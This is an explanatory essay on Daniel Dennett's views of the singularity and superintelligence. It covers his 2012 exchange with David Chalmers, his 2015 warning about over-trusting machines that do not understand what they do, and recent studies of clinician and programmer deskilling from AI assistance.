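# Daniel Dennett on the singularity and superintelligence, 2012 to 2019

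## Background: Dennett's view of minds and the argument for a singularity

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) was an American philosopher who taught at Tufts University and directed its Center for Cognitive Studies. In books such as *Consciousness Explained* (1991), *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he tried to explain how minds could arise in a purely physical world, first through natural selection and later through culture as well. Between 2012 and 2019 he also took part in the debate over the singularity, or intelligence explosion, in which each generation of intelligent systems designs a more intelligent one, leading rapidly to superintelligence (intelligence far above the human level).

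Dennett thought that the prospect of a singularity distracted people from the nearer danger of placing too much trust in machines that do not understand what they are doing. He had spent his career arguing that a machine could really think, so his scepticism about the singularity did not start, as many sceptics' does, from the conviction that no machine could.

### Competence without comprehension

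In *'A Perfect and Beautiful Machine'*, an essay in The Atlantic in June 2012, Dennett argued that skill does not always come from understanding, and he credited Charles Darwin and Alan Turing with showing why. He called what they found "competence without comprehension", or doing a task well without understanding the task or why the method works. Most people assume that skill does come from understanding, which is why schools prefer explanation to rote learning. Dennett agreed that explanation is nearly always the right way to teach a child.

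Before Darwin, the obvious explanation of a well-designed thing was a designer cleverer than the thing. Natural selection produces eyes and wings without a designer, because organisms vary, some variants leave more offspring, and the offspring inherit the variation over many generations. A hostile critic, Robert MacKenzie, complained in 1868 that Darwin had put "Absolute Ignorance" in the place of "Absolute Wisdom", and called this a strange inversion of reasoning. In *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), Dennett accepted the insult as an accurate summary. There is a good reason for a cuckoo chick to push its host's eggs out of the nest, since it then gets more food, but the chick does not know the reason. Dennett's favourite case was the Australian cathedral termite, whose mounds regulate temperature and gases although, as Tufts Now quotes him, there is "no architect termite".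 He compared the mounds with Antoni Gaudí's Sagrada Família in Barcelona. Prospect's review of the 2017 book noted that both have their shapes for reasons, but that only Gaudí had the reasons in mind.

Turing's case concerns arithmetic. In the early twentieth century a "computer" was a person, often a woman with a mathematics degree, who calculated tables for navigation or gunnery. In a 1936 paper, Turing broke this work into steps so simple that none required judgement. In Dennett's example, a clerk might have trouble telling 99999999999 from 9999999999 at a glance, but a mechanism can compare them a few digits at a time. A machine that performs all the steps does the arithmetic without any part of it understanding arithmetic. Turing also proved that a single machine of this kind could carry out any computation that any other such machine could.

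Dennett held that neither evolution nor the computer starts with understanding, and that understanding arises by degrees from parts that have none. In his idiom, a processor "sorta" understands addition because it reliably adds when instructed to, and a chess program sorta understands that its queen is in danger. Builders can treat each level as a dependable component of the next, until the components are capable enough to make up something that deserves to be called comprehending. Dennett saw no line at which real understanding begins. He said that a small child sorta understands her own sentence "Daddy is a doctor", and that he sorta understood E=mc². So the phrase "competence without comprehension" does not imply that machines can never comprehend. In the 2009 paper he wrote that as a system becomes more competent, it becomes less persuasive to insist that it has no comprehension at all.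 His later warnings about machines that do not understand were about the machines then in use.

Other philosophers objected most strongly to Dennett's extension of this theory to consciousness. He held that conscious experience, as people ordinarily conceive of it, is a "user-illusion", a simplified picture that helps its user while hiding the machinery, as folder icons do on a computer screen. Thomas Nagel, reviewing the 2017 book in The New York Review of Books, found much of the account of competence true and insightful. But he thought Dennett was denying the obvious about consciousness, since a person cannot be mistaken about having the experience of seeing red. This dispute matters much more to whether a machine could feel anything than to what it could do.

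### "Robots made of robots"

Dennett (1994) made his shortest case for machine minds in *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds*. He argued that people are conscious and are also a sort of robot, because they are physical mechanisms designed by natural selection that run on the same principles as digestion or self-repair. A conscious machine, unlike a perpetual motion machine, would therefore break no law of nature.

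He then considered four arguments that a conscious robot is impossible. To those who think consciousness needs an immaterial mind-stuff, he replied that science had already explained magnetism and reproduction, which once looked just as supernatural. To those who think only organic matter can be conscious, he granted that the speed and compactness of living tissue might be hard to match, but he saw this as an engineering problem that could be solved by using organic parts. He thought the idea that consciousness must be born and not manufactured was close to superstition, because an atom-for-atom copy of a person would be as conscious as the original. He took more seriously the objection that robots will always be too simple. A single human cell contains machinery beyond anything engineers could then build, and if consciousness needed all that detail, the cost would be absurd. But it might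 not need it, since artificial heart valves work well and are far simpler than natural ones. He said his own doubts rested on "mundane, economic reasons, not theoretical reasons". At the time he was on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology team building Cog, a humanoid robot intended to learn through a long artificial infancy.

Dennett's view had not changed by March 2019, when he debated the philosopher David Chalmers in Brooklyn. In the transcript, which John Brockman published that year as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, Dennett calls human beings "robots made of robots made of robots" and says conscious AI is possible in principle, with "absolutely no secret ingredients". He immediately adds that "we're not going to see it", and compares it to a bridge across the Atlantic, which is also possible but which nobody will build because it would cost too much and be foolish.

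Cost and pointlessness are weaker barriers than impossibility, and they can change. They also apply mainly to machines built to be conscious agents, which Dennett thought the world already had plenty of. His Atlantic essay gives surprising support to the argument for a singularity when it discusses machines that improve themselves. He wrote that nothing in Turing's scheme prevents computers from "redesigning themselves, leaving their original designer far behind", which is very nearly the mechanism of the singularity.

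### Good's reasoning and Chalmers's premises

The statistician I. J. Good described that mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). If a machine far surpassed every human being at every intellectual activity, it would also surpass them at designing machines. It would design better machines than people can, and those would design still better ones, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Good expected that first machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry and its successors to be made by machines.

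For decades this argument circulated mostly outside universities. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated it with explicit premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to name the step they rejected. He used three terms. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. AI+ exceeds the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

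1. Absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.
2. Absent defeaters, if there is AI, then AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Absent defeaters, if there is AI+, then AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

To be cautious, Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat better than even. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples include wars, energy shortages and a decision not to go ahead, which Chalmers judged the most likely. He avoided defining a defeater as anything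 that would prevent a singularity, because that would have made the conclusion trivially true.

Chalmers gave two arguments that there will be AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it (simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour), and that such an emulation would be an AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Both arguments rest on assumptions that Dennett had defended for years. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pressed a weakness in the evolutionary argument in a commentary on the article: intelligence may evolve only by extraordinary luck, and any creature that asks how likely this is will find itself on a planet where intelligence did evolve. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 response to the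 commentaries, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people create AI. Some methods are extendible, meaning that people can easily improve them to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not extendible, and neither is brain emulation, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain itself. Machine learning is extendible because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Chalmers thought that AI would come either from an extendible method or from one that soon led to an extendible method.

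### The proportionality thesis

The argument depends mostly on the step from AI+ to AI++. The first system more intelligent than its creators exceeds them by some amount, δ. If that system can build a successor at least δ more intelligent than itself, and each successor can do the same, the series eventually passes any given level of intelligence. Each step relies on the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

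A small calculation shows how much the outcome depends on the size of later gains. Two cases both start at a level of 100, and the first generation gains 10%. In one case, every later generation also gains 10%. In the other, Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns, the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on.

| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
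| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133 | 118.4 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 |

The series reaches the hundredfold mark at the 49th generation if gains are constant, but never gets past about 121 if each gain is half the previous one. The computer scientist Toby Walsh makes the same objection in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He starts with a bigger first step and argues that a system could improve itself infinitely often and still never more than double its intelligence. He thought diminishing returns were normal in AI research, where early successes come easily and later ones are harder.

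Capability does not always level off when gains shrink, though, because it depends on how fast they shrink. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) works out the conditions for a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, in which capability becomes infinite at a finite date. The gains must add up to infinity, while the times between generations must add up to a finite total. Shrinking gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet the first condition. Even enormous gains do not produce a singularity if the generations do not also get shorter. Chalmers's argument did not need infinite capability, since superintelligence in his sense is a finite distance away and a limited number of steps would reach it.

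He defended the thesis briefly and conceded that he had no knockdown argument. He suggested that the difference in ability between Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. One example from within the human range is weak support for a claim about systems far outside it. In the 2012 reply he repeated a parody by a teacher in a Berkeley audience, in which training a teacher who surpasses all others at teaching, including at teaching teachers, should lead to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, presumably because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. The argument about AI has the same form, so its form cannot settle whether designing AI is different.

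*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reviews attempts to measure the "returns to research effort", a quantity r that indicates whether fully automated research would outpace the growing difficulty of further progress. If r is below 1, progress fades. The paper concludes, from limited data and simplified models, that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion. It finds mixed evidence on whether a shortage of computing power would. By 2026, the productivity gains from automating AI research had not reached the level that would set off an explosion, but those from newer systems were probably getting close. This evidence makes Chalmers's thesis more likely, but falls well short of proving that progress would continue all the way to AI++.

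### Intelligence without a single scale, and without consciousness

This argument assumes that intelligence is a single quantity, which many researchers dispute. Chalmers therefore gave a second version that doesn't mention intelligence. It assumes there is some capacity G, such as programming ability, such that systems with more G can build systems with proportionately more G. It also assumes that people can build systems that exceed them in G, and that some other capacity H that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, rises when G rises far enough. If those conditions hold, both G and H increase explosively. How closely such capacities are linked is an open question, and Chalmers thought a link between G and scientific ability more plausible than one between G and happiness.

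Neither version of the argument has a premise about consciousness. Chalmers stipulated that, for the purposes of the argument, intelligence is a matter of behaviour and dispositions to behave, so a system with superintelligent outputs counts as superintelligent whether or not it is conscious. He is best known for the further-fact view, on which facts about consciousness do not follow from the physical facts alone, but in his 2012 reply he wrote that this view plays "only a marginal role" in the article. A reader who thinks, as Dennett does, that people are robots made of robots has less reason than most to resist the premises. Dennett's 2012 commentary is nevertheless mostly about consciousness.

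## The 2012 reply to David Chalmers

Dennett wrote his commentary for a symposium on Chalmers's article in the Journal of Consciousness Studies. The guest editor, Uziel Awret (2012), recalls in his *Introduction* that he and Chalmers came up with the idea at the closing party of the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, where Chalmers had lectured on the singularity. The plan was to invite philosophers, AI researchers, science fiction writers, biologists and others to comment, and then have Chalmers answer them.

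The commentaries filled two issues. Chalmers counted 26, by authors who included nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers. By his tally, about four articles held that a singularity was likely, and another eleven or so leaned that way or at least discussed it sympathetically. About seven rejected it outright. He called Dennett, the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Jesse Prinz mildly sceptical because they played the idea down without quite saying that a singularity would not happen.

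Dennett could not easily have joined the outright sceptics, because some of them doubted that the brain is a machine that engineers could copy. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, in Awret's summary, argued that the brain is not computational. Dennett had spent decades arguing against such views. He also had little in common with the other two mild sceptics, Hanson and Prinz. Hanson thought Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be significant, because human intelligence is growing anyway. Prinz suspected that people already live in a simulation, and that its makers would destroy humanity before it built anything threatening.

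### The singularity article as a mystery story

Dennett (2012) opens *The Mystery of David Chalmers* by praising Chalmers's singularity article as clear, fair and scholarly. He also calls it "a mystery story of sorts", a cunning trap whose solution, if it is one, comes only at the end, and says that Agatha Christie never built anything tighter. According to Chalmers, Dennett thought the article was only superficially about the singularity and was really about Chalmers's view of consciousness. Dennett was puzzled about how someone so friendly to machine minds could still hold the further-fact view.

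Chalmers called this a misreading, and the structure of the 2010 article supports him. He takes up consciousness well after he has finished arguing that superintelligence is coming, when he asks how people could live alongside superintelligent systems. He would prefer that they become superintelligent themselves, probably by uploading, which means moving the processes of the brain onto a computer. Anyone considering this needs to know whether the upload would be conscious, because continuing to exist without feeling anything would hardly count as survival. Chalmers gives the question about five of the article's 59 pages, and his case for a singularity does not depend on them.

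Dennett was not alone in his puzzlement, though. Chalmers said in both articles that he had met it before.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The dispute involves two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether the physical facts settle the facts about experience. On the further-fact view they do not, so someone who knew everything physical about a mouse could still not work out what it is like to be one. Chalmers sorts philosophers by how they respond to this apparent gap in knowledge. A type-A materialist denies that the gap exists, and Chalmers names Dennett as an example. A type-B materialist, such as Ned Block, accepts the gap but still holds that experience is physical. Chalmers is a property dualist, who thinks the gap exists because experience involves something in nature beyond the physical.

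The other question is which systems are conscious. Chalmers and Dennett were both functionalists about this, in the sense that they thought consciousness depends on how a system's parts are organised and not on whether the parts are alive. Chalmers supports this view with a thought experiment.

Suppose a tiny device attaches itself to one of a woman's neurons, records how the neuron responds to its inputs, and then replaces it. The surrounding neurons receive the same signals as before, so she behaves as she always has. More devices replace her other neurons one by one until her brain is entirely artificial. At every stage she says she is conscious, as she would have without the devices. Her experience must vanish at some point, fade gradually, or last to the end.

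If her experience vanished all at once, a single replacement would have to make the difference between a full mental life and none. Chalmers thinks this very unlikely, and the replacement could be split into smaller ones until the whole difference depended on a minute part of a neuron. If her experience faded, she would at some stage, for example, see only in black and white while describing the colours of a sunset and swearing that nothing had changed. She would be thinking normally yet be deeply wrong about her own experience, which Chalmers also finds hard to believe. He concludes that her experience would last, and therefore that a machine organised like a brain would be conscious.

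Philosophers call this the fading qualia argument, after their word for the felt qualities of experience. A companion, the dancing qualia argument, is meant to show that the artificial brain would also have the same experiences as the original. Both assume that a device can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does.

Dennett had described a similar case in his 1978 story "Where Am I?", in which either the narrator's brain or a computer copy of it can control his body, and he cannot tell which is in charge. Chalmers apologised for not citing the story, which he said had significantly influenced his discussion of uploading.

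Dennett liked the replacement arguments but thought they counted against Chalmers's own view. In Awret's summary, he held that Chalmers's 1996 work on gradual replacement shows the further-fact view to be unfounded. Presumably he reasoned that the fading story seems absurd because it separates what the woman experiences from everything she says, notices and does. If that separation really is absurd, then fixing the workings of her brain also fixes her experience, and no further fact remains. A defender of the further-fact view can answer that the separation is at least logically possible, even if it never happens. Dennett responded that mere logical possibilities should not be taken seriously.

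Chalmers replied that fading experience would be strange but not contradictory, and that logical possibility is exactly what divides his view from Dennett's. He then argued that even if fading were contradictory, Dennett's conclusion would not follow, because the thought experiment shows only that if either a brain or its artificial copy is conscious, so is the other. It does not explain why either is conscious. Someone who thinks the physical facts about neurons leave experience unexplained should therefore think the same about chips. In Chalmers's view, the thought experiment leads to type-A materialism, which denies that gap, only for someone who already accepts it about neurons.

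This second reply seems right. A pair of scales can show that two sealed parcels weigh the same without showing what either weighs. But Dennett's challenge still has some force against the way Chalmers combines his views. The fading argument is persuasive because it is hard to believe that a healthy person could be that wrong about her own experience. This does not surprise Dennett, who thinks experience is nothing beyond what the brain does. Chalmers sees it as a regularity in nature that might have been otherwise, and he accepted that the thought experiment makes it plausible without proving it. He compared the reasons for thinking a machine is conscious with the reasons for thinking other people are, which are good but not conclusive.

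Towards the end of the exchange, Dennett offered seven possible motives for Chalmers's resistance to type-A materialism, which Chalmers summarised as "faith, fame, Freud, and so on". Chalmers thought this hopeless as an explanation because a great many people share his reasons. He named Ray Kurzweil and the psychologist Steven Pinker, both widely seen as committed materialists. He allowed that many intelligent people might be subject to the same subtle illusion, and noted that Dennett had tried to describe one in his more serious work. He also complained that Dennett had misquoted him as saying that no argument could shake his intuition, so there was no point in offering any. Chalmers said that he welcomed counterarguments as long as they did not assume their conclusions.

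### Measuring intelligence

Dennett's remarks on the singularity itself were brief. Wei Dai, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, quoted the main passage in lukeprog's (2012) thread *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity* and complained that Dennett had dismissed the idea "without really saying why". Chalmers found one concrete objection in the commentary, Dennett's argument that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it is supposed to measure.

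The choice of measure matters, as Chalmers had acknowledged in 2010. Suppose each generation of machines scores ten times as high as the one before, with scores of 100, 1,000 and 10,000. If testers record the logarithm of each score instead, the same machines get 2, 3 and 4, and the gains are 50% and then 33%. Growth that looks explosive on the first scale looks like diminishing returns on the second. Chalmers dealt with this by considering only measures that roughly match people's intuitive judgements of intelligence, so he had already built in some of the human-centredness that Dennett objected to.

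In his reply, Chalmers argued that using a human-centred measure does no harm, because it at least captures something that people care about. If machines are going to surpass people enormously in that respect, the conclusion is important whatever else the measure leaves out. He added that the argument might also work with a less human-centred measure that humans had not devised. The earlier version of his argument, about particular capacities, shows that he did not need a general measure of intelligence.

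Dennett could have made a better objection, that mental abilities might not go together in machines as they do in people. People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, so a single score is a good guide to a person's other abilities. A machine could score far above any human on a test and lack many of the abilities that usually go with a high score. Chalmers raised this difficulty himself, remarking that intelligence might correlate much more strongly with the ability to calculate than with wisdom. He answered that the abilities need to go together only in some type of system that people can build, not in every possible machine. That assumption is weaker but still needs evidence. Put this way, Dennett's point would not rule out an explosion in programming ability, but it would make it less certain that anything else people care about would follow.

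Chalmers pointed out that the objection, as stated, did not dispute any premise of the argument. He was also mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, which he suspected might decide the whole question. Dennett was well placed to address it, because he had written for years about how design improves without a designer. Whether better designers reliably produce still better designers is a similar question. His 2012 commentary suggests that he found the singularity hard to take seriously, but it gives readers little reason to share that view.

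### The Internet as the nearer danger

In a passage that Wei Dai quoted on LessWrong, Dennett also called thinking about the singularity "a singularly imprudent pastime", because it drew attention away from a much more serious threat that had already arrived, the Internet. He thought that the Internet, though "much less wonderful than the Singularity", had already "enslaved" people or was well on the way to doing so.

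The computer scientist Drew McDermott had made a similar complaint in his commentary, citing environmental catastrophe and nuclear war instead of the Internet. Chalmers replied to Dennett and McDermott together that a topic can be important even if another is more important, and that there are enough people in the world to think about both. He argued that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it, which would leave thousands to think about the Internet and millions to think about the environment. He added that the hundred might achieve nothing, but that nobody could judge whether the effort was worthwhile without first doing much of the thinking.

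Chalmers was asking for very little, since a hundred people was about one in every seventy million alive in 2012. To resist him, Dennett would have had to argue that the chance of a singularity was far below 1%, or that even a small group working on it would do real damage to work on the Internet. He comes closest in the quoted passage when he says that the threat from the Internet, by contrast, "shows no sign of being an idle fantasy", which mocks the idea that a singularity is likely but doesn't estimate its probability.

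Dennett's complaint, however, was about attention, which can be scarce even when researchers are plentiful. Chalmers's reply works if a hundred researchers study the singularity, but it would not work as easily if the subject came to dominate public discussion of technology, or took up most of the money and political effort available for dealing with technology's dangers. Whether that happens is an empirical question that neither man tried to settle in 2012.

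Dennett's worry about dependence could be right even if the singularity is not a distraction. People might rely too heavily on the Internet whether or not anyone is thinking about superintelligence, and they could be "enslaved" in his sense by machines that have no will of their own. He returned to the subject in 2014 with a short piece for the collection *What Should We Be Worried About?*. Tufts University's *Publications* lists the piece as "Living without the internet for a couple of weeks". A year later he applied the same worry to artificial intelligence.

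## The 2015 essay: trusting machines that do not understand

In 2015 the website Edge asked scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think. Dennett answered with a short essay, *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015), that compared the singularity to the playground warning that anyone who sneezes, belches and farts at the same moment will die. Both sound just plausible enough to pass on, and both have a good punch line ("We'd be ruled by robots!"). He defined the singularity as AI surpassing its creators and taking over the world, which adds a takeover that Chalmers's argument had not included. The comparison does little to refute anyone, since a story can be fun to repeat and still be true. Dennett spent most of the essay on a danger he thought was much closer, that people were about to hand control of their affairs to machines that cannot think.

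### One sensible step after another

Nobody sensible does long calculations on paper when a calculator is faster and almost never wrong. Few people memorise train timetables that they can look up on a phone, and a GPS device keeps track of a driver's position better than the driver can. Dennett called the process of handing such tasks to machines insidious because each step "makes good local sense". People put civilisation on autopilot through many small decisions, most of them correct, without ever deciding to do so.

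He expected medicine to go the same way, and gave the example of Watson, the IBM system that had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. If Watson turned out to be better than human experts at diagnosis, he wrote, doctors would be morally obliged to use its results, and any doctor who defied it would be asking for a malpractice suit. Watson proved a poor example. Dennett says in Brockman's transcript of the 2019 debate that some of what IBM advertised was "hype, to put it politely", and in 2022 IBM sold the data and analytics business of Watson Health to an investment firm. But his argument was conditional, so it applies to any machine that proves better than doctors at diagnosis.

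Dennett had no objection to handing over "the drudgery of thought" to machines, as long as people did not delude themselves about what the machines understood and somehow kept their own skills from wasting away. He doubted people would do either. As a result, "basically clueless machines" would have authority "far beyond their competence", and society would be helpless whenever the machines shut down.

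Dennett was troubled by the machines' cluelessness, although he had argued for years that a system can do a task superbly without understanding it, as the cuckoo chick does when it clears the nest. The chick's behaviour works only in nests like those in which it evolved. A creature that understood what it was doing would have a better chance of noticing that conditions had changed. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan raised the same difficulty about machines in their own answer to the Edge question, excerpted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*. They argued that people do not really know how these systems produce their results, so they cannot easily tell when a machine has reached a part of the problem that it handles badly.

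### ELIZA, Cog and "false advertising"

Dennett thought people would go on deluding themselves because they see minds so readily. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a shallow chatbot, and was dismayed when it persuaded people that they were having a heart-to-heart conversation. Dennett (2019) pointed out in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* that decades later, very intelligent people who knew little about programming were still falling for simple tricks at the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on Turing's test.

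He had watched the same thing happen with Cog, the robot he worked on at MIT. In the 2019 debate he recalled taking a teaching assistant to see it when its arm was clamped to a bench, detached from its shoulder. She shook its hand and screamed "It's alive!" The arm had elastic actuators, so it did not move like a clunky machine, and that was enough to prompt her reaction. Some MIT students were already meeting to discuss their moral obligations to Cog, which in Dennett's view was nowhere near conscious.

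He blamed designers for exploiting this weakness and traced the habit to Turing, whose test rewards a machine for fooling its judges. He thought products such as Siri and Watson had a "paper-thin" human manner that misled people about how much the products understood. Dennett called this "Disneyfication" and false advertising, and wanted people to condemn it. He expected the commercial pressure to make machines seem human to be worst in elderly care, where customers would want company as well as help with meals.

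These stories are good evidence that people will credit a machine with life or feeling, but the argument also depends on people then trusting its judgement too much. Someone could grow fond of a robot without taking its medical advice, and many drivers follow a GPS device without thinking of it as a person. Much over-trust probably comes from a machine's record of being right. After two hundred correct answers in a row, a user has little reason to check the next one, and a plainer interface would not change that.

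### "Options become obligatory"

In the 2015 essay Dennett summed up the decline of unused skills as "Use it or lose it". He widened the point in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, whose last chapter is called "The Age of Post-Intelligent Design". According to The Economist's review of the book, *How humans became intelligent*, he ended by doubting that computers would soon develop genuine comprehension and worrying that over-reliance on them might erode the institutions and practices on which human comprehension depends. This would be worse than many individuals forgetting how to read maps, because a person can relearn a skill from others only while somebody still teaches it.

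In 2019 Dennett gave the idea a slogan, "Options become obligatory". People accept a small disadvantage to gain a new power, and before long they cannot thrive without it. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but primates lost the ability after they came to live largely on fruit. The loss does no harm while there is fruit to eat, but it killed many sailors who spent months at sea without any. Dennett also listed clothes, cooked food, vaccinations and smartphones as dependencies, and these examples show that dependence is often worthwhile.

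So the argument depends on which skills people lose. At the debate Dennett asked whether anyone in the room knew how to extract square roots by hand, as he had learned to do in about eighth grade. Losing that skill has done very little harm, because calculators are cheap and almost always right. The loss is more serious when, as with diagnosis, the machine may be unavailable at a bad moment or people need the skill to catch the machine's mistakes.

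### When the machine really is better

People can give a machine too much authority even when it is provably better than any doctor on one collection of cases, because they go on to use it for others. This resolves an apparent conflict between Dennett's conclusion and his remark that doctors would have a duty to use such a machine. Deferring to the machine is not over-trust in the cases where it has been shown to be better.

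Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose a machine is right in 95% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones, while a doctor is right in 90% of both. In a trial where 5% of the cases are unfamiliar, the machine scores about 93% and beats the doctor. In a hospital where 20% are unfamiliar, it scores 88% (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60), so the doctor should decide. But the hospital adopts the machine because of the trial. The doctor's accuracy then falls from 90% to 80% because he seldom makes a diagnosis unaided. Deferring to the machine is now the right choice, but patients get a correct diagnosis 88% of the time, down from 90% before the hospital adopted it.

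| Who decides | Doctor in practice | Doctor out of practice |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor, in every case | 90% | 80% |
| The machine, in every case | 88% | 88% |
| The machine in familiar cases, the doctor in unfamiliar ones | 94% | 92% |

The doctor's decline also makes the mistake hard to undo. A doctor in practice is the better choice once unfamiliar cases exceed about 14% of the total, but a doctor out of practice is better only once they exceed about 43%.

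In the bottom row of the table, somebody can tell which cases are unfamiliar and sends only those to the doctor. Even a doctor who is out of practice then brings the hospital to 92%, compared with 90% before it had the machine. Results would fall below 90% only if the doctor's accuracy on unfamiliar cases dropped below 70%. Dennett's pessimism therefore depends on how well people can tell which cases the machine can't handle reliably, and on how far their own skills fall.

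### Doctors with and without the machine

A trial summarised by NEJM Clinician offers evidence on whether doctors notice bad advice from AI. In the trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o), and about 70% did. Researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious clinical errors deliberately inserted. The physicians exposed to the faulty advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, so their training did not fully protect them. But the trial had no group without AI advice, so part of the gap may reflect how much the good advice helped the other group. Because the errors were planted, the trial also cannot show how often a chatbot misleads doctors in ordinary use.

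The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy. Late in 2021, four centres in Poland introduced a system that marks suspected polyps on the doctor's screen. They used it only on some days, so doctors still did some examinations unaided. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided examinations from the three months before the system arrived with those from the three months after. The same 19 doctors did both sets. They found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

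In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies at the centres also nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 counting the aided ones, so the doctors may simply have been tired or rushed. He also wonders whether anyone could lose decades of skill in three months. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the instrument, which could greatly affect what they found.

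A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used an AI detection system and then stopped. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the system, then with it, then without it again. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations in the first phase, 39.5% in the second and 36.3% in the third. The six experienced doctors' rates barely changed, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse in the last phase than in the first. The trial could have missed a modest loss among the less experienced doctors, since three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

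The two results may well be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using the machine on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once the machine is gone. If they are right, the Polish doctors had become less attentive but had not lost their ability, which is a milder problem than the one Dennett described. It would still matter to patients examined on days without the machine. The Polish system marked spots on a screen and had no face or personality, so whatever went wrong did not depend on anyone mistaking it for a colleague.

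So far the Polish study is almost the only direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after exposure to AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for such evidence and found no other study. There is far more evidence that AI helps while it is running. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials, with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. That gain of eight percentage points is larger than the six-point loss in the Polish study. If both figures held at one clinic, it would find more adenomas than before it adopted AI, as long as it used AI in more than about 43% of its examinations.

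That estimate is rough. The two figures come from different patients, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that exposure to AI may have already lowered the unaided scores in some of the trials, which would exaggerate the benefit. Some clinics see no benefit. A three-month trial at Zhou's own institution found detection rates of 40.1% with the machine and 41.8% without it. Still, on present evidence, a patient has more reason to want the machine switched on than to worry about its effect on the doctor's skills.

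### Skills that people never acquire

Dennett's phrase "use it or lose it" applies to people who already have a skill. Beginners who have always had the machine might never develop one. Researchers can test this more cleanly than they can test skill loss, because they can choose at random who gets help.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Some had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution, and the others worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without help. According to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The widest gap was on debugging questions, which test the skill a person needs to supervise a machine that writes code. The assistant did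 not save a significant amount of time on average, partly because some programmers spent so long writing questions for it.

The programmers used the assistant in different ways. Those who had it do all the work took about 19.5 minutes and scored 39% on the quiz. Another group let it write the code and then worked to understand it. This group took about 24 minutes and scored 86%. But the groups were small, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious or able ones may have chosen the better one. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it is unclear whether the gap would have lasted.

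*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants solved puzzles alone, then with help available on request, then alone again. Those who asked for help did worse in the final round, and people asked more often when help cost them less. Those who asked may already have been struggling, so this result is weaker evidence that the help harmed their performance than a comparison between randomly assigned groups would be.

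At least one result points in the other direction. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with a polyp detector later did better colonoscopies. They studied only six doctors, using existing records. The results may differ because a detector shows a trainee where to look and leaves the rest of the examination to the trainee, whereas a coding assistant can do the entire job.

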